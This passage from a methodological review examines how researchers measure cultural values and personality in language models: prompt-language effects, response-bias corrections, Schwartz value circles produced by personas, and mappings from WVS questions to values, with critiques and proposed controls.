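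The shared lean is also fairly robust to changes in the prompt. Mistral-7B started at 3.66, so even if its whole shift of 2.4 units had gone towards survival values, it would still have been on the self-expression side of the average country. Gemma2-2B started at 0.88, so a shift of only 0.5 would make it cross over. These results all come from the same ten questions in English, but Wightman and colleagues used a different survey and newer models and found a similar lean towards richer and more western Europeans.

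The evidence therefore supports the claim that most of these models lean towards self-expression. Naming the country that a model most resembles is justified only if that country remains the closest when the researcher reverses the options, changes the tone and handles refusals differently.

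## Experiments that change the language of the prompt

Reversing a rating scale should not change a model's answers, so researchers can count any shift as noise, but a shift between languages is harder to classify. Many researchers ask a model the same questions in two or more languages and treat differences in its answers as a finding about culture. They assume that text in a language reflects the values of the people who write in it. A model learned its Chinese mostly from Chinese writers, so on this assumption a prompt in Chinese should bring out the values common in their writing.

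This requires, first, that the text in a language comes from people with similar values, which is doubtful for English. Most English training text comes from individualist countries such as the United States, but many people in Singapore and Malaysia also speak English, as the researcher Lu Doris Zhang points out in *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), MIT Sloan's press release about one of these studies. Second, it requires that the model keeps what it learned from each language at least partly separate. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the inner workings of models which suggests that they represent a concept with largely the same neurons in every language. This makes the second assumption less obvious but doesn't refute it, because a model could still draw on different concepts in different languages.

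### Other reasons for a difference

Answers can differ between languages for at least four reasons that have little to do with the values of the people who write in them:

- **Translation.** The two versions may ask different things. In the official WVS questionnaires, the English question about whether "having casual sex" is justifiable becomes, in German, a question about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. The Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage.
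- **Response style.** A model may agree more readily, or choose higher numbers, in one language whatever the question is.
- **Uneven competence.** Models have seen far more text in some languages than in others, so they may reason less well or refuse more often. When researchers told GPT-4 to answer value questions from the perspective of a human, it gave a usable answer 92 percent of the time in Japanese and 36 percent in Persian.
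- **Inferred nationality.** A message in Chinese suggests a Chinese user, and the model may adapt its answer to that person. An American consultant might do the same for a Chinese client without holding Chinese values.

Translation problems can be hard to spot. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate humans and AI on several qualities. With English prompts, the models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive, but with Chinese prompts there was almost no difference. The researchers had the Chinese wording translated back into English and found that it meant being considerate of others rather than sensitive to their emotions. The meaning had also shifted for productivity, the other quality on which the models distinguished humans from AI only in English. Translation doesn't explain every difference,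 because ratings of intrinsic worth also differed somewhat between the languages even though the check found the two wordings equivalent.

### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on four measures of social orientation (how far people put themselves or their group first) and three of cognitive style (how analytically or holistically people think). They ran each measure 100 times in English and 100 in Chinese, starting a new conversation each time.

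| Measure | Sample task | Result in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivism (social orientation) | Rate the statement "I respect decisions made by my group" | More agreement |
| Closeness to others (social orientation) | Choose the pair of overlapping circles that best shows a person's relationship with family or colleagues | More overlap |
| Causes of behaviour (cognitive style) | Read about what somebody did, then rate how far personality and circumstances caused it | More weight on circumstances |
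| Logic against intuition (cognitive style) | Judge this argument: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy | More likely to reject the argument |
| Expectation of change (cognitive style) | Estimate the chance that two kindergarteners who fight will become lovers as adults | Higher estimates |

Both models shifted in the direction that studies of Chinese and American people would predict. When prompted in Chinese, they also more often answered that it depended on the situation, or gave a range instead of one number.

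Lu and Zhang describe the effects as "medium to large by behavioral science standards" in Dolan (2026), *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, a news article about the study. Those standards were made for people and can mislead here. The usual measure of effect size, Cohen's d, is

d = (average in Chinese − average in English) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here measures how much one model's repeated answers differ, whereas in a study of people it measures how much people differ from one another. Suppose the averages are 0.2 points apart on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation among people is 1.0, d is 0.2, which counts as small. If the standard deviation of a model's repeated answers is 0.25, the same gap gives a d of 0.8, which counts as large. A large d therefore shows that the model's shift is consistent from run to run,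 but not that it is as big as the difference between Chinese and American people.

The study also included a practical test in which the models recommended advertising slogans. For an insurance company, GPT tended to recommend "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese. This shows that the language of a request can change the advice a user gets. It is weaker evidence about the model's own orientation, because a company that asks in Chinese probably has Chinese customers, and a slogan about family may suit them.

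In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues kept the prompts in English but told the model that it was an average person born and living in China. Its answers moved close to those it had given in Chinese, so users can get a similar shift without changing the language. The result also strengthens the rival explanation that the model infers a nationality from the prompt's language, since mentioning China in English was enough to produce the pattern that the researchers attribute to the Chinese language.

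The variety of tasks makes some of the other explanations less likely. A general tendency to agree in Chinese could raise the collectivism scores, but it would also make the model accept more of the logical arguments, and the model accepted fewer. Weaker reasoning in Chinese could explain the logic result but is unlikely to explain the choice of circles. No single one of these explanations accounts for all the results, although a different one could apply to each task.

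### A replication with different questions

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues used only 4 to 12 items per task and did not publish them. Repeating those items 100 times cannot show whether a model would answer other items the same way. Sun and Wang therefore wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight models from 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 from the United States, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B from China. They set the temperature to 0 and asked for a reason with every answer.

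| Experiment | Average difference, Chinese minus English | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a situation will improve (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.005 | DeepSeek +0.03, Qwen +0.02 |
| Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | 0.02 | Qwen +0.57, GPT −0.18, ERNIE −0.18 |
| Logical arguments (yes or no) | 0 | none |
| How a relationship will develop (1 to 7) | −0.004 | GPT +0.23, Kimi −0.30 |

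They conclude that the language of the prompt has a minimal effect. The averages across models support this, but the language did change some models' answers. In the three experiments with rating scales, 7 of 24 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Two of them, Qwen's and GPT's on the causes of behaviour, remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The changes had no consistent direction, so they cancelled out in the average. This inconsistency still counts against the idea that Chinese makes models in general more holistic.

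How much it counts against Lu and colleagues' own results is another matter, because the two sets of experiments are less alike than the word "replication" suggests:

- The first experiment is supposed to stand in for three scales of collectivism. In its sample item, two people are in conflict, and the model estimates how likely their relationship is to improve. That says nothing about putting the group before oneself.
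- In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, the prompt told the models in both languages to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed the very difference under test.
- The published template also forbids assumptions about cultural background and asks for a neutral rating when the scenario doesn't give enough evidence. Both rules would push answers in the two languages together.
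- The results for logical arguments are reported as the proportion answered correctly, which was 40 percent for one group of items and 34 percent for the other. Guessing would give about 50 percent on yes-or-no questions, so leading models from 2025 are unlikely to have done that badly. Something may be wrong with the scoring.

The experiment on relationships is the closest to the original. GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings in Chinese, as GPT-4 had when rating the chance of change, but the two results agree only if most of the new items describe a change. Sun and Wang also repeated the overlapping-circles task, using four pictures, and only ERNIE's choices depended on the language.

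*Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique, on the grounds that it neither clarified the original study nor challenged its conclusions enough. Three months after the critique appeared, Lu and Zhang warned in Dolan's article that their findings come from two model versions and may not hold for others. The newer versions may really behave differently. To find out, someone would have to give the original items to the new models, or the new items to the old ones.

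### When two models move in opposite directions

Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on a different set of eight tasks, some of which involved pictures. The two models answered the questions, and their developers' image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, drew the pictures. The researchers ran each task 100 times for each combination of model and language, at a temperature of 1.

In one test of holistic thinking, respondents pick which two of three things go together. They score higher for choosing more holistic pairs, such as a seagull with the sky instead of with a dog.

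| | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Average of the two | 7.10 | 7.04 |

Hu and colleagues report that language had no significant effect on the average across models, and write that the language of the prompt failed to bring out the expected way of thinking. That average is a poor test because the models disagreed so much. GPT-4o shifted by 1.6 points in the direction Lu and colleagues would predict, and ERNIE shifted almost as far in the opposite direction.

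Other tasks gave mixed results. With Chinese prompts, the models put slightly more of the blame for a colleague's lateness on collective causes (3.05 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale), as Chinese people tend to. With English prompts, they mentioned more objects when describing a scene, although attention to the background is thought to be more typical of East Asians. Hu and colleagues call this a "cultural reversal". Nearly all of the difference came from ERNIE, which mentioned 13.06 objects in English and 11.56 in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that English prompts produce longer descriptions, in which case the number of objects is a poor measure of attention.

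Several of these results are hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues used other AI models to count the objects and classify the emotions, and instructed them in the same language as the original prompt. In the drawing task, these judging models counted an average of 10.71 extra objects in landscapes from Chinese prompts and 8.91 in those from English prompts. The image generators may have drawn more objects in response to Chinese, or the judging models may have counted more when instructed in Chinese. Judging both sets of images in both languages would distinguish these explanations.

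Hu and colleagues propose that models have a "machine culture" of their own, an unstable mixture of contradictory patterns that no human population has. Their main example comes from a task in which models rate how often they would ideally feel various emotions. Americans usually rate exciting feelings higher than Chinese people do, while Chinese people usually rate calm feelings higher. The models rated both kinds higher when prompted in English than in Chinese. In all 100 English runs, ERNIE rated calm feelings at 5.00, the top of the scale. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a "service persona", an endlessly positive manner that models acquire when developers train them to be helpful.

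That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which would require a version of the model from before that training. Response style would explain the pattern more simply. Schwartz's correction for it is to look at how a respondent ranks things relative to one another:

| | Exciting feelings | Calm feelings | Exciting minus calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 4.52 | 4.93 | −0.41 |
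| Chinese prompt | 4.12 | 4.72 | −0.60 |

Relative to calm feelings, the models rate excitement more highly in English, which matches the human pattern. This result isn't reliable either, because the English rating for calm feelings was already near the top of the scale. Researchers can thus interpret the same figures as a reversal, a service persona or an ordinary cultural difference, depending on how they treat the scale. The data do show that these two models don't switch cultures in the way bilingual people are said to, but they don't show that the models share a new culture.

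### Eleven languages and four countries

With only two languages, a difference that has nothing to do with culture still has an even chance of pointing in the predicted direction. Using more languages gives a stricter test, because researchers can check whether the answers in many languages match those of people in many countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, did this with ten models, 63 questions from the VSM and the WVS, and 11 languages, each paired with one country or region. They tested the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, between November 2024 and April 2025. They used official translations of the questions where these existed, and otherwise machine translations corrected by first-language speakers.

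They compared three kinds of prompt. The first was in the country's language and asked the model to reply as a human, without naming a country. The second was in the same language but asked for the perspective of someone from that country, such as a Turkish person. The third asked for that perspective in English. For each question, they then correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with those of the people there.

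| Prompt | Average correlation, VSM dimensions | Average correlation, WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Country's language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Country's language and perspective | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country's perspective | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing only the language moved answers about as much as naming a country did. On the WVS questions, the average spread between countries, relative to the mean answer, was 0.16 when only the language changed and 0.18 when only the perspective did, compared with 0.21 among people. But the differences produced by language had little to do with how people in those countries differ, and adding the local language to a cultural prompt made the match worse on this measure. One would expect this if much of the difference between languages came from translation or response style, which add variation but no information about culture.

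Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also correlated models' answers to 23 WVS questions with countries' answers, to see which country's overall pattern a model matched. In each cell below, the first number is the correlation with the country the prompt was meant to target, and the second is the correlation with the Netherlands.

| Target | Country's language only | Country's language and perspective | English, country's perspective |
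|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.38 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.73 |
| India | 0.25 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.20 / 0.57 |
| Egypt | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.17 |

When asked in Chinese, the models resembled the Dutch far more than the Chinese. Whatever the prompt, their answers usually stayed closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan is in this group because its people answered much as people in the other three countries did. Egypt is the main exception. English prompts that asked for an Arab perspective moved the models away from the Netherlands, but their answers then matched Iran (0.67) and Turkey (0.62) better than Egypt. The models may have given a general picture of a Muslim country, though four of the 23 questions were never asked in Egypt, so the comparison with Egypt is less exact.

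The choice of questions probably brings the models' answers closer to those of these four countries. Ten of the 23 questions ask whether things such as abortion, homosexuality or sex before marriage are justifiable, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté chose those ten because countries differ so much on them. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but were consistently tolerant on some of these ten. "Close to Dutch values" may therefore mean little more than "tolerant about sex and family life", and the models might have been closest to other countries on a questionnaire about work or politics.

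Skill in a language is evidently not enough to make a model answer like the people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural*, by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using several sizes of Google's Gemma models and successive OpenAI models. Gemma models that were better at a language agreed more closely with its speakers, but this was not true of the OpenAI models. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its agreement with people better than its language ability did. Consistency should matter for purely statistical reasons, because random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with anything else.

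### Controls that would separate the explanations

A researcher could rule out most of the rival explanations with fairly cheap additions to these experiments.

A researcher can check for translation effects by commissioning several independent translations of each question. If two Chinese versions produce answers as far apart as the Chinese and English versions do, translation alone could explain the difference between the languages. Translating the questions back, as in the study of human and AI ratings, shows which items changed meaning and should be dropped. Comparisons between human populations face the same problem of measurement invariance, but it is easier to study in models because one model can answer every version.

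To check for response style, a researcher can add reverse-keyed items and questions on which the two populations are known to agree. Hu and colleagues happened to include one question of the second kind. Americans and East Asians are equally likely to pick the face with the bigger smile as the more excited one, but the models picked it 87 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Chinese, a significant difference. Americans and East Asians do differ on which face they would rather be, and there the models' figures were 73 percent in English and 65 percent in Chinese. Five points of that eight-point gap, which looks cultural, could therefore come from something that also affects questions with no cultural difference.

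To test whether a model simply reasons worse in Chinese, researchers should pair the argument about cigarettes with arguments that have neutral content, such as "all A are B". A model that reasons badly in Chinese would fail those too, while a model that relies on intuition over logic would fail only when the conclusion is implausible. Researchers should also report refusals separately for each language.

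A researcher can test whether a model infers the user's nationality from the language of the prompt by varying the language and the user's stated nationality independently. Suppose a model's average collectivism score on a seven-point scale is 4 in English and 5 in Chinese when the prompt gives no nationality. The table shows two invented sets of results from prompts that state a nationality.

| | American user, English | American user, Chinese | Chinese user, English | Chinese user, Chinese |
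|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model infers nationality from the language | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| The language itself changes the answer | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Researchers should state in the prompt where the user comes from without asking the model to play that person, because playing a role tests a different ability.

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* comes close to this design. The researchers described a friend with signs of depression to ChatGPT-4o, in English or Chinese. The friend was either a native Chinese speaker living in China or a native English speaker living in the United States. Ratings of depression were 1.5 points higher in English than in Chinese, but 2.3 points higher for the friend in China than for the one in the United States. Using Chinese lowered the ratings, but it should have raised them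 if its only effect was to suggest that the friend was Chinese. The model also recommended a therapist more strongly in English (81) than in Chinese (72), while the friend's background made no significant difference to the strength of the recommendation.

So at least one model's answers depend on the language itself, not only on who the conversation appears to be about. However, the experiment varied the friend's background, not the user's, and translation or response style could still explain the result. Researchers could also compare users from countries that share a language, such as Brazil and Portugal. If a model gives Brazilian and Portuguese users the same answers in Portuguese, and those answers resemble neither country's, the language is affecting the answers without making them reflect either population's values.

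## Testing whether answers reflect a value or a response habit

A model that chose option 4 on every question would give the same answers in every language, tone and run, but its answers would contain no information about values. Few models are that extreme, but if part of each answer comes from such a habit, a scale can look reliable without measuring the construct it was written for.

### Separating the trait from the bias

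The most thorough test for this problem concerns personality and attitudes to risk, not values. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 instruments to 56 models trained to follow instructions. Five of the instruments make up a 300-item personality questionnaire, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measure risk preference through self-ratings and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and 1,507 people had completed them.

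They describe each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is random error. The key k is 1 for a forward-keyed item, on which a high answer means more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

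Over many items the random error roughly averages out. That leaves two equations, one for the average answer to forward items (F) and one for the average raw answer to reverse items (R):

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Solving them gives θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model's answers to neuroticism items on a scale from 1 to 5 average 4.2 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse ones. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. The model is only slightly above the midpoint in neuroticism, but it picks numbers almost a full point too high. A researcher who used only the forward items would score it at 4.2 and call it very neurotic, while one who used only the reverse items, flipped as usual, would score it at 2.4 and call it rather calm.

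The same equations show why respondents differ from one another. If two respondents differ only in the trait, the one with more of it has a higher F and a lower R. If they differ only in bias, the one with more of it has a higher F and a higher R. Across a whole group,

covariance of F and R = variance of b − variance of θ

So F and R correlate negatively when the trait varies more than the bias, and positively when the bias varies more. If trait and bias are unrelated and random error is negligible, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ is the correlation between F and R. For example, if the correlation is 0.68, bias accounts for 84 percent of the variation.

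### Bias in 56 models

| Correlation of forward and reverse averages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number on every personality item, but leaving them out only lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, since the correlations hardly change when the reverse items contain no negation.

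Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the habit isn't simply one of agreeing. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased, but not significantly so. In April and May 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested the other ten, which were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. These models' average bias was about half that of the open models, but more than twice that of the average human profile.

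That last comparison is unfavorable to the models, because people's opposite response habits cancel out when averaged. Compared with individual people, the proprietary models had about the same typical bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

The bias also explains why a questionnaire can look reliable when models answer it. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items in the models' answers, compared with −0.41 in people's answers.

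The equation predicts this pattern. After the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, two items with the same key have a covariance of var(θ) + var(b), and two items with opposite keys have a covariance of var(θ) − var(b). When all the items have the same key, the bias raises the covariance of every pair, so the items seem to agree more than the trait alone would make them. In a balanced instrument, the bias nearly cancels across pairs, so almost all the agreement comes from the trait.

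These results are about differences between models. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, the bias share would be 100 percent, however agreeable they were. The finding therefore most weakens claims that one model has more of a trait than another. A bias that raises some models' scores and lowers others' is less able to explain a lean that nearly all models share, such as the one towards self-expression.

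It is still unclear whether value questionnaires have the same problem. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones. Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the models saw more about personality tests in training. If so, the bias on a well-known value questionnaire might be closer to that on the personality tests.

### Value scales that cancel the bias

Every portrait in the PVQ describes somebody who holds a value, so the questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items. On the equation above, a model's average rating for value v is θᵥ + b, and its average over all the portraits is θ̄ + b, where θ̄ is its average level across the values. Schwartz's centring subtracts one from the other:

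(θᵥ + b) − (θ̄ + b) = θᵥ − θ̄

Centring removes a bias b that is the same for every item. Hofstede's formulas also remove it, since (m07 + b) − (m02 + b) = m07 − m02. Meyer and colleagues' result therefore casts doubt on raw value scores much more than on centred ones.

A habit of giving high ratings can also inflate alphas calculated from raw (uncentred) ratings. In their review of tests, Didenko and colleagues list alphas of 0.76 to 0.96 for Value Portrait, a test that scores only items on which people's ratings rise with their PVQ scores. If those alphas come from raw ratings, the habit could have produced them.

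The cancellation works only if the bias is the same on every item, and it can fail in at least three ways:

- The items may use different scales. The four power distance questions, for example, use three different scales. A model that leans half a point towards agreeing lowers m23, the only answer on an agreement scale, by 0.5 and gains 12.5 points of power distance.
- The answers may reach the end of the scale. Take a model whose unbiased ratings on a six-point scale would be 5 for self-direction and 2 for power. With a bias of 2 it answers 6 and 4, because it can't answer 7, and the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.
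- The habit may stretch answers instead of shifting them. A model that prefers extreme options can double every distance from the midpoint, and centring leaves the doubled gaps in place.

Removing the bias does not guarantee that a value remains, either. The centred scores could consist mostly of random error.

The Inglehart–Welzel map is only partly protected against a habit of choosing high numbers. On the traditional–secular axis, this habit makes God look more important, which counts as traditional, and abortion look more justifiable, which counts as secular, so the two effects partly cancel. On the survival–self-expression axis, only the question about homosexuality has a ten-point scale, so no other question offsets a high answer to it. When a model rates the justifiability of homosexuality at 10, a researcher should check whether it also gives high numbers where they would count as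 traditional.

Response habits can also vary with wording and language. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models yes-or-no versions of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence from a legal text is a definition. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement.

GPT-4o seems to have a different habit. When the prompt offered both options, it chose the first one for 2,129 of 3,394 English questions. When asked whether it agreed with that option, it said "yes" only 1,417 times. When asked whether it disagreed, it said "no" only 1,476 times. Both counts would have been 2,129 if its answers were consistent, so it rejected the option too often under both wordings. It seems either to reject an option presented alone or to favour the first option when it sees two.

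In German, GPT-4o accepted the suggested option 234 times, compared with 132 times when it was given both options. These tasks show that a model's response habits can differ between languages, but they involve classifying legal texts, so they do not show how the model answers questions about values.

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half the items, so that a 6 means "very much like me" for some portraits and "not like me at all" for others. This would be easy to do, but they have not yet tested it. Reversing the scale on every item did not help in their study, presumably because a bias towards certain numbers still affects all the items alike.

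Another option is a *Q-sort*, in which respondents place statements in a fixed number of slots, from least to most like them. Because everyone fills the same slots, respondents can't rate every statement higher or use the extremes more often than others do. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses a Q-sort of 140 statements, placed from −4 to 4, to compare how values are organised in people and in models.

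### Substitutes for a sample of people

Schwartz's theory predicts that neighbouring values correlate positively and opposite values negatively. Testing this requires respondents who differ. Researchers who study language models use several models, one model playing different people (*personas*), or repeated random draws from one model. In the invented data below, each cell gives the self-direction rating, then the conformity rating.

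| Source of the differences | First | Second | Third | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, no persona | 5, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | +1 |
| One model, three personas | 6, 1 | 4, 3 | 2, 5 | −1 |
| One model, three draws | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | none can be computed |

Comparing models shows whether those that value independence more also value conformity less. In this example they don't, because each model gives lower ratings than the one before, and the three sets of ratings are identical after centring. Real comparisons also have fewer independent respondents than they seem to. For example, Meyer and colleagues counted the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents, although the same company trained both.

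Personas test whether a model can describe different kinds of people coherently. The model in the table does this perfectly, but its default orientation could be anything. Repeated draws show whether any random variation in the default orientation has a structure. A researcher who finds Schwartz's circle among personas has therefore not found it among models or in any model's default answers.

Centring complicates all three comparisons. Centred scores add up to zero when every value has the same number of items, so with ten equally variable values the average correlation between them is exactly −1/9. Some negative correlations will appear even if the answers are random, so the test of the theory is which values correlate negatively.

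### Which prompts reproduce the circle

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models the 57-item PVQ, which measures 19 values. They used five prompts and ran each one 300 times. One prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The others also told the model to answer as

- a person with a certain value, for example someone who cares about "obeying all rules and laws"
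- a person of a certain age, gender, job and hobby
- a character whom the model had described earlier
- a person with a certain title and surname.

To compare the results with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, they took three steps:

1. They correlated the scores for every pair of values across the 300 runs.
2. They used *multidimensional scaling*, which places the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. For people, the map is roughly Schwartz's circle.
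3. They rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances that remained. A perfect match scores 0.

The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.7.

| | Instructions only | Value | Age, job and hobby | Character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
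| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Naming a value in the prompt worked best or tied for best in five of the six models. With the instructions alone, the models either hardly varied between runs or answered inconsistently across portraits of the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot be treated as an individual with coherent priorities but can, with a suitable prompt, produce a population of coherent individuals.

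The success of the value prompt may look circular because the prompt names what the questionnaire measures. The named values come from another questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and some of the wording is similar. For example, one prompt describes a person who makes sure never to "upset or annoy others", much like the PVQ's portrait for conformity.

The prompt names only one value at a time, but the models also gave high scores to that value's neighbours on the circle, and scores fell steadily towards the opposite side. For most of the models, the curve was close to a sine wave. If a model had raised only its score on the named value, every pair of values would have had about the same slightly negative correlation, and no circle would have appeared.

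A curve of that shape is enough to produce the circle. Suppose a persona whose named value lies at angle α gives a value at angle φ a score of cos(φ − α). If the personas are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. With 19 values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95, while values at a right angle correlate at 0 and values on opposite sides at −1.

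### Turning survey questions into Schwartz values

In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic value system. They put 242 WVS questions to 106 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each question in 625 invented situations, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and the respondent's place in a hierarchy.

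The researchers used a majority vote of five language models to determine which of Schwartz's ten values each question measures. A respondent's score on a value is the average answer to its questions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers scored about 95,000 people from the survey the same way. Most models' scores were further from those of their closest country than any two countries' scores were from each other.

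Zhang and colleagues did not centre the scores, so a response habit could account for much of this distance. A model with the same priorities as the average person, but with scores 0.31 higher on all ten values, would be √(10 × 0.31²) = 0.98 from the human average. That is also the average distance for the closed models in the study's main table. The actual models did not differ from people this uniformly, since they also ranked the values differently. Because WVS scales run in both directions, a habit of choosing high numbers would partly cancel out, but a habit of calling everything important would not. Centring the scores would show how much of the distance remains.

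The human results raise the same suspicion. Zhang and colleagues sorted respondents into five types, and one type, which includes 24 percent of them, scores low on all ten values. If values are priorities, as Schwartz defines them, nobody can rank all ten below the others. These people may just have answered more cautiously than the rest.

The assignment of questions to values is also doubtful. All five models chose stimulation and conformity as the values for the question about how important friends are, and Zhang and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign of high confidence. But Schwartz's theory places friendship under benevolence, and models that learned from similar text can easily make the same mistake.

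Another study, *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), checked such a mapping against human data. Three language models assigned WVS questions to six basic moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. The assignments for three of the six failed when the researchers compared them with a questionnaire written to measure those concerns. For care, answers to the WVS questions varied across cultures in the opposite direction to scores on the questionnaire.

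Zhang and colleagues also use repeated wrong answers as evidence of a stable core of values. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict which emoji went with a tweet, they often repeated the same wrong answer. That is evidence of a stable habit, but choosing the wrong emoji does not express a preference for one goal over another. The researchers also assume, without testing it, that the ten scores form Schwartz's circle.

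### Having values or knowing how they fit together

Rozen and colleagues' personas did form the circle, which a random response habit could not have produced. But a model could produce the circle without holding the values its personas express, just as a novelist can write a convincing monk and a convincing gambler without sharing the values of either. The novelist needs to know that people who love risk tend to care less about security, and a model could have learned that from stories, arguments and the published literature on Schwartz's theory.

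There is direct evidence that models have this knowledge. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models which of the ten values each of 1,000 short Russian texts expressed. The prompt listed the values without defining them. The models' first choice was right 68 percent of the time, and their first three choices included the right value 89 percent of the time.

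When the models were wrong, they chose a neighbouring value in 51 percent of cases and an opposite value in 6 percent. If the errors had reflected only each model's general preference for certain labels, those figures would have been 24 and 11 percent. Some of these errors are debatable, because both human annotators agreed with the reference answer on only 61 percent of the texts. But the models' errors follow the circle of values even though Chetvergov and colleagues never asked the models what they preferred.

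Knowledge is therefore enough to explain the persona results, and it fits the inconsistent answers under plain instructions better than held values do. If a model had its own organised priorities, we would expect at least its answers about the same value to be consistent without a persona. The inconsistency is weaker evidence about current models, because the newest models in Rozen and colleagues' study date from 2024.

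An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests a better test, which is to change one value and check whether the others shift as Schwartz's theory predicts. They tried to change one value at a time in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. In Qwen, a prompt raised the score for power from 0.44 to 0.85 while the other values changed little, which they report as an advantage. But under Schwartz's theory, a person who came to care much more about power should care less about universalism and benevolence. Either the scores don't measure Schwartz's values, or the prompt changed the answers about power without affecting any wider set of priorities.

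A researcher could repeat this by training the model on examples that concern only power, instead of prompting it, and then giving it centred or forced-choice questions without a persona. If universalism fell and achievement rose, although neither appeared in the training examples, the model's default answers would be organised more like a person's values. If only power changed, the circle would probably be something the model has learned about people.

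## Scenario and ranking tests written for models

Models know how Schwartz's values fit together, and they may also have learned the published questionnaires in training. Many researchers therefore write new tests.

### What models know about published questionnaires

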